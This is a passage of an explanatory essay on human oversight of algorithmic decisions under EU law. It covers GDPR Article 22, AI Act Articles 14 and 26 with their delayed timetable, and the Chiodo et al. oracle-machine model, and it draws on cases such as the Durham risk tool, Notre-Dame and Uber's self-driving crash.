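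The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, suggests in its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) that where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the system is deciding and arrange effective oversight. One of its examples is a program that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision about custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the rating. The paper disclaims any legal interpretation, so this presumption is only advice. The advice is good because the organisation is best placed to find out what its officers do when they disagree with the program.

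Article 22 protects the loan applicant and gives the loan officer no rights. But it helps the officer indirectly, because a bank that wants her to count as the decision-maker has to let her make decisions.

The European Commission has proposed changing the article. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that the article would no longer be "a prohibition with limited exceptions". EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) then reported that an early draft from the Council, which represents the member states' governments, appeared to drop the change. The Council agreed its position on the whole package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported the next day that the Council still had to negotiate with the other EU institutions, so the amendments were not yet law.

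### What must an overseer be able to do?

The AI Act imposes duties on the "provider" of a high-risk AI system, usually the company that develops it, and on the "deployer", the organisation that uses it. High-risk uses include many in hiring, law enforcement and biometric identification. Under European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must supply the system in such a way that the people overseeing it can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

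- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide "in any particular situation" not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop it, with a button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

If a system identifies people from biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This requirement does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where the law considers it disproportionate.

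The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must keep the system's logs for at least six months and, for uses listed in the Act, tell people when it uses the system to help make decisions about them.

These rules cover some of what gives an operator effective authority better than others:

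| What the operator needs | What Articles 14 and 26 provide |
|---|---|
| Independent information | Help with understanding the system and its output, but no express right to other evidence |
| Time | Nothing express, though "support" could include it |
| Competence | Competence and training |
| Power to act | The ability to override and stop the system, and the authority to do so |
| Protection if she overrules the system and is wrong | Nothing express |

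A regulator could read "necessary support" as including a right to enough time, since a hiring manager without time to watch the recorded interviews can hardly have that support. It could also read "authority" as ruling out punishment for every mistaken overruling. The power to disregard an output in any particular situation is also hard to reconcile with a hospital rule that lets a doctor do so only if she can prove on the spot that the output is wrong.

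The duty on automation bias looks weaker. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses too much on providers to adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that a duty to enable awareness is hard to enforce. A provider that puts a warning in the manual still cannot reduce an official's caseload. Awareness also may not be enough, since the Pakistani physicians followed planted errors despite their training. An inspector could learn more from catch trials, but neither article mentions them.

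### When do these duties begin?

As of December 2026, Articles 14 and 26 do not yet apply. They were due to take effect for the listed uses on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them. European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities as the main reasons. It leaves the overseer's abilities and the duty to assign competent people as they were but changes the timetable:

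| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The duty to promote staff's "AI literacy", in a weaker form since 27 July 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 14 and 26 for the listed high-risk uses, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | The same articles for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | The deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

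Employers used to have to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they must take measures to support the development of AI literacy among staff, but they need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

The exemption for older systems may matter more than the delay. A private employer using hiring software that was on the market before December 2027 will face the high-risk duties only if the software's design changes significantly after that date. The exemption also covers new copies of an unchanged model. Software companies update their products often, so the exemption's reach will depend largely on which updates regulators consider significant.

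Some operators will get their protection from other laws. In civil aviation, the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes aviation rules, so an airport controller probably cannot rely on Article 14 directly. For some other products, the Commission may limit duties, including those in Article 14, where existing law protects people equally well. It may not limit the deployer's duty to assign competent people.

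### What is the person there for?

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) warns that adding a person to oversee an algorithm does not by itself improve outcomes and should not serve to deflect accountability. It calls oversight "effective" only if it has a tangible benefit, such as preventing harm. In 2020, the English exams regulator used an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. An advisory group looked at the algorithm but had no power to change how the regulator applied it.

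The paper is less convincing when it attributes the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 partly to overreliance on automation. By its own account, the pilots distrusted the software that kept pushing the nose down, but they struggled to override it because they were poorly trained and lacked information.

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) say lawmakers keep making such mistakes because they fall into a "MABA-MABA trap", named after the phrase "men are better at, machines are better at". Lawmakers notice something that algorithms do badly and add a person to do it, forgetting that combining people and machines creates new problems. Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to say what the person is for and then regulate the whole arrangement, as they do with railways and nuclear reactors. They do not argue for or against human involvement.

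"Humans in the Loop" distinguishes nine roles for a person involved in an algorithmic decision, and an official who reviews flagged benefit claims would need different things for each. To correct errors, she needs the file and enough time to read it. To protect a family's dignity, she has to listen to them, even if she rarely changes the result. If her role is to slow the process down, a compulsory two-day wait might work just as well. If she is there so that somebody can be held accountable, she needs real power over the decision. Otherwise she becomes what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for failures she had little control over. Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which is too broad for her employer to tell which of these roles she has.

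A fire at Notre-Dame cathedral in Paris shows what can go wrong when a person is given the wrong job. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) report in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* that French fire alarms never call the fire brigade automatically, to avoid false callouts. In April 2019, the cathedral's system detected a fire, but its message did not give the exact location. An employee on his third day sent a guard to check, who climbed to the attic of the wrong building. Over 30 minutes passed before anyone called the fire brigade. It was reasonable to have a person check for false alarms, but the brigade could have set off while the guard was checking.

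Ben Green reviewed the evidence on government policies that require human oversight of algorithms. As Chiodo and colleagues summarise him, he concluded that these policies generally fail to fix the underlying flaws in controversial algorithms, and that they make the algorithms seem legitimate and shield the agencies and vendors from accountability. Green proposes that institutions, rather than individual operators, oversee the algorithms.

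The Dutch benefits scandal supports the first part of his argument, because officials' manual checks did not stop the harm. Sele and Chugunova found that giving a human a role makes people more willing to use automated decisions, which gives some support to the second part.

But abolishing the rules would not create the institutions Green wants, and it would remove protections that do not depend on the official being more accurate than the program. OQ's claim to an explanation of her score depended on Article 22. The woman whose record included her pet's medication needed somebody with the power to correct it. Green's second charge is also most serious where a signature satisfies the law, and the SCHUFA ruling makes it less likely that a signature will be enough. It therefore seems better to keep the rules, require organisations to show that their overseers prevent harm, and add institutional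 review of whether to use the system at all.

### Three ways to involve a person

Laws that require "meaningful" or "effective" oversight do not specify how a person and a system should work together. Chiodo and colleagues try to make this more precise with the mathematics of computation. They treat the person and the system together as an "oracle machine", a program that can pause, question an outside source (here, the person) and continue with the answer. A question counts as a "real query" only if different answers can lead to different results, not counting an emergency stop.

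Let *x* be the facts of a case, *T(x)* what the machine works out from them, and *f* the person's answer to whatever the machine shows her. The three set-ups are then:

| Set-up | How the result comes about | Example: a route planner |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | The result is *T(x)*, unless the person stops the machine | The driver takes the suggested route or ignores it |
| Endpoint action | The result is *f(T(x))*, the person's one answer at the end | The driver chooses among several routes |
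| Involved interaction | Each answer can change what the machine does and asks next, with no fixed limit on the number of questions | The driver says she wants to visit her brother, and after some questions the program suggests a train |

A fixed list of 20 yes-or-no questions would not amount to full involved interaction, because it is mathematically equivalent to a single choice among 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations of answers. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge, however, that a person can easily answer 20 questions but cannot choose among a million options.

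They argue that the law should require at least endpoint action in high-stakes decisions, and ideally involved interaction. If the system asks a loan officer during the calculation whether an applicant's postcode is relevant, she can spot a problem that she would never see in a finished score.

Their scheme is less good at identifying people who only sign off on an algorithm's output. They classify the bank in the SCHUFA case as trivial monitoring because, they say, its staff looked only at the score. But the judgment states that low scores nearly always led to refusals, not that staff looked at nothing else. The formal definition also treats a loan officer who could say yes or no as facing a real query, even if she always follows the score. It therefore captures what her answer could change, which is closer to formal than to effective authority.

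Chiodo and colleagues also claim an unavoidable trade-off between attributing legal responsibility and explaining the outcome. In endpoint action, the person makes one choice, so it is easy to say what she did, but she may not know how the machine arrived at the options. In involved interaction, she sees and influences more of the process, but her answers and the machine's questions affect one another, which makes it hard to tell whether she or the machine caused a mistake. Better oversight can therefore make it harder to establish who was responsible.

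The trade-off is real, but "unavoidable" seems too strong, because good records can reduce it. They reason that a process which is hard to predict is equally hard to explain afterwards, but anyone with a record of the moves can replay a chess game that nobody could have predicted. The oracle machine is deterministic, so with a full log an investigator could rerun it with one of the person's answers changed and see whether the result changes. This test would be incomplete, because a different answer might have led to different questions, and nobody knows how she would have answered those. It would also be much harder with software that keeps changing.

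The person who made the last choice is the easiest to blame, but blaming that person can be unfair. Chiodo and colleagues suggest that courts could learn from British asbestos cases in which nobody could tell which employer's fibres had caused a worker's cancer. Judges made each employer liable in proportion to the exposure it caused, so an employer that accounted for 30% of the exposure paid 30% of the damages. This approach would stop a developer or employer from making the operator pay all the damages. But while years of exposure are easy to measure, there is no obvious way to measure how much a confusing screen contributed to a bad decision.

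### A comparison with the United States

The United States has no nationwide counterpart to Article 22, which limits what a computer may decide without a person. Some US rules instead require people to consult a computer, as Kentucky's law on risk scores did with judges.

An American case also shows what can happen when the law holds the operator responsible only after the harm. In March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian. According to Chiodo and colleagues, the car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept misclassifying her, because nobody had programmed it to recognise jaywalkers. It first warned the employee at the wheel 0.2 seconds before impact. The employee had been looking down for about six seconds, allegedly at a phone. Only the employee faced criminal liability, although investigators had also criticised Uber's safety culture.

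The employee should have been watching the road. But nobody could have done much with 0.2 seconds' warning, and Uber expected its operators to keep their hands and feet hovering over the controls without touching them. Under rules like Articles 14 and 26, an inspector could have raised both points with Uber before the car went on the road. However, the two articles do not determine how a court should divide the blame after a crash. In 2025, Chiodo and colleagues knew of no such case that had come before an EU or British court.
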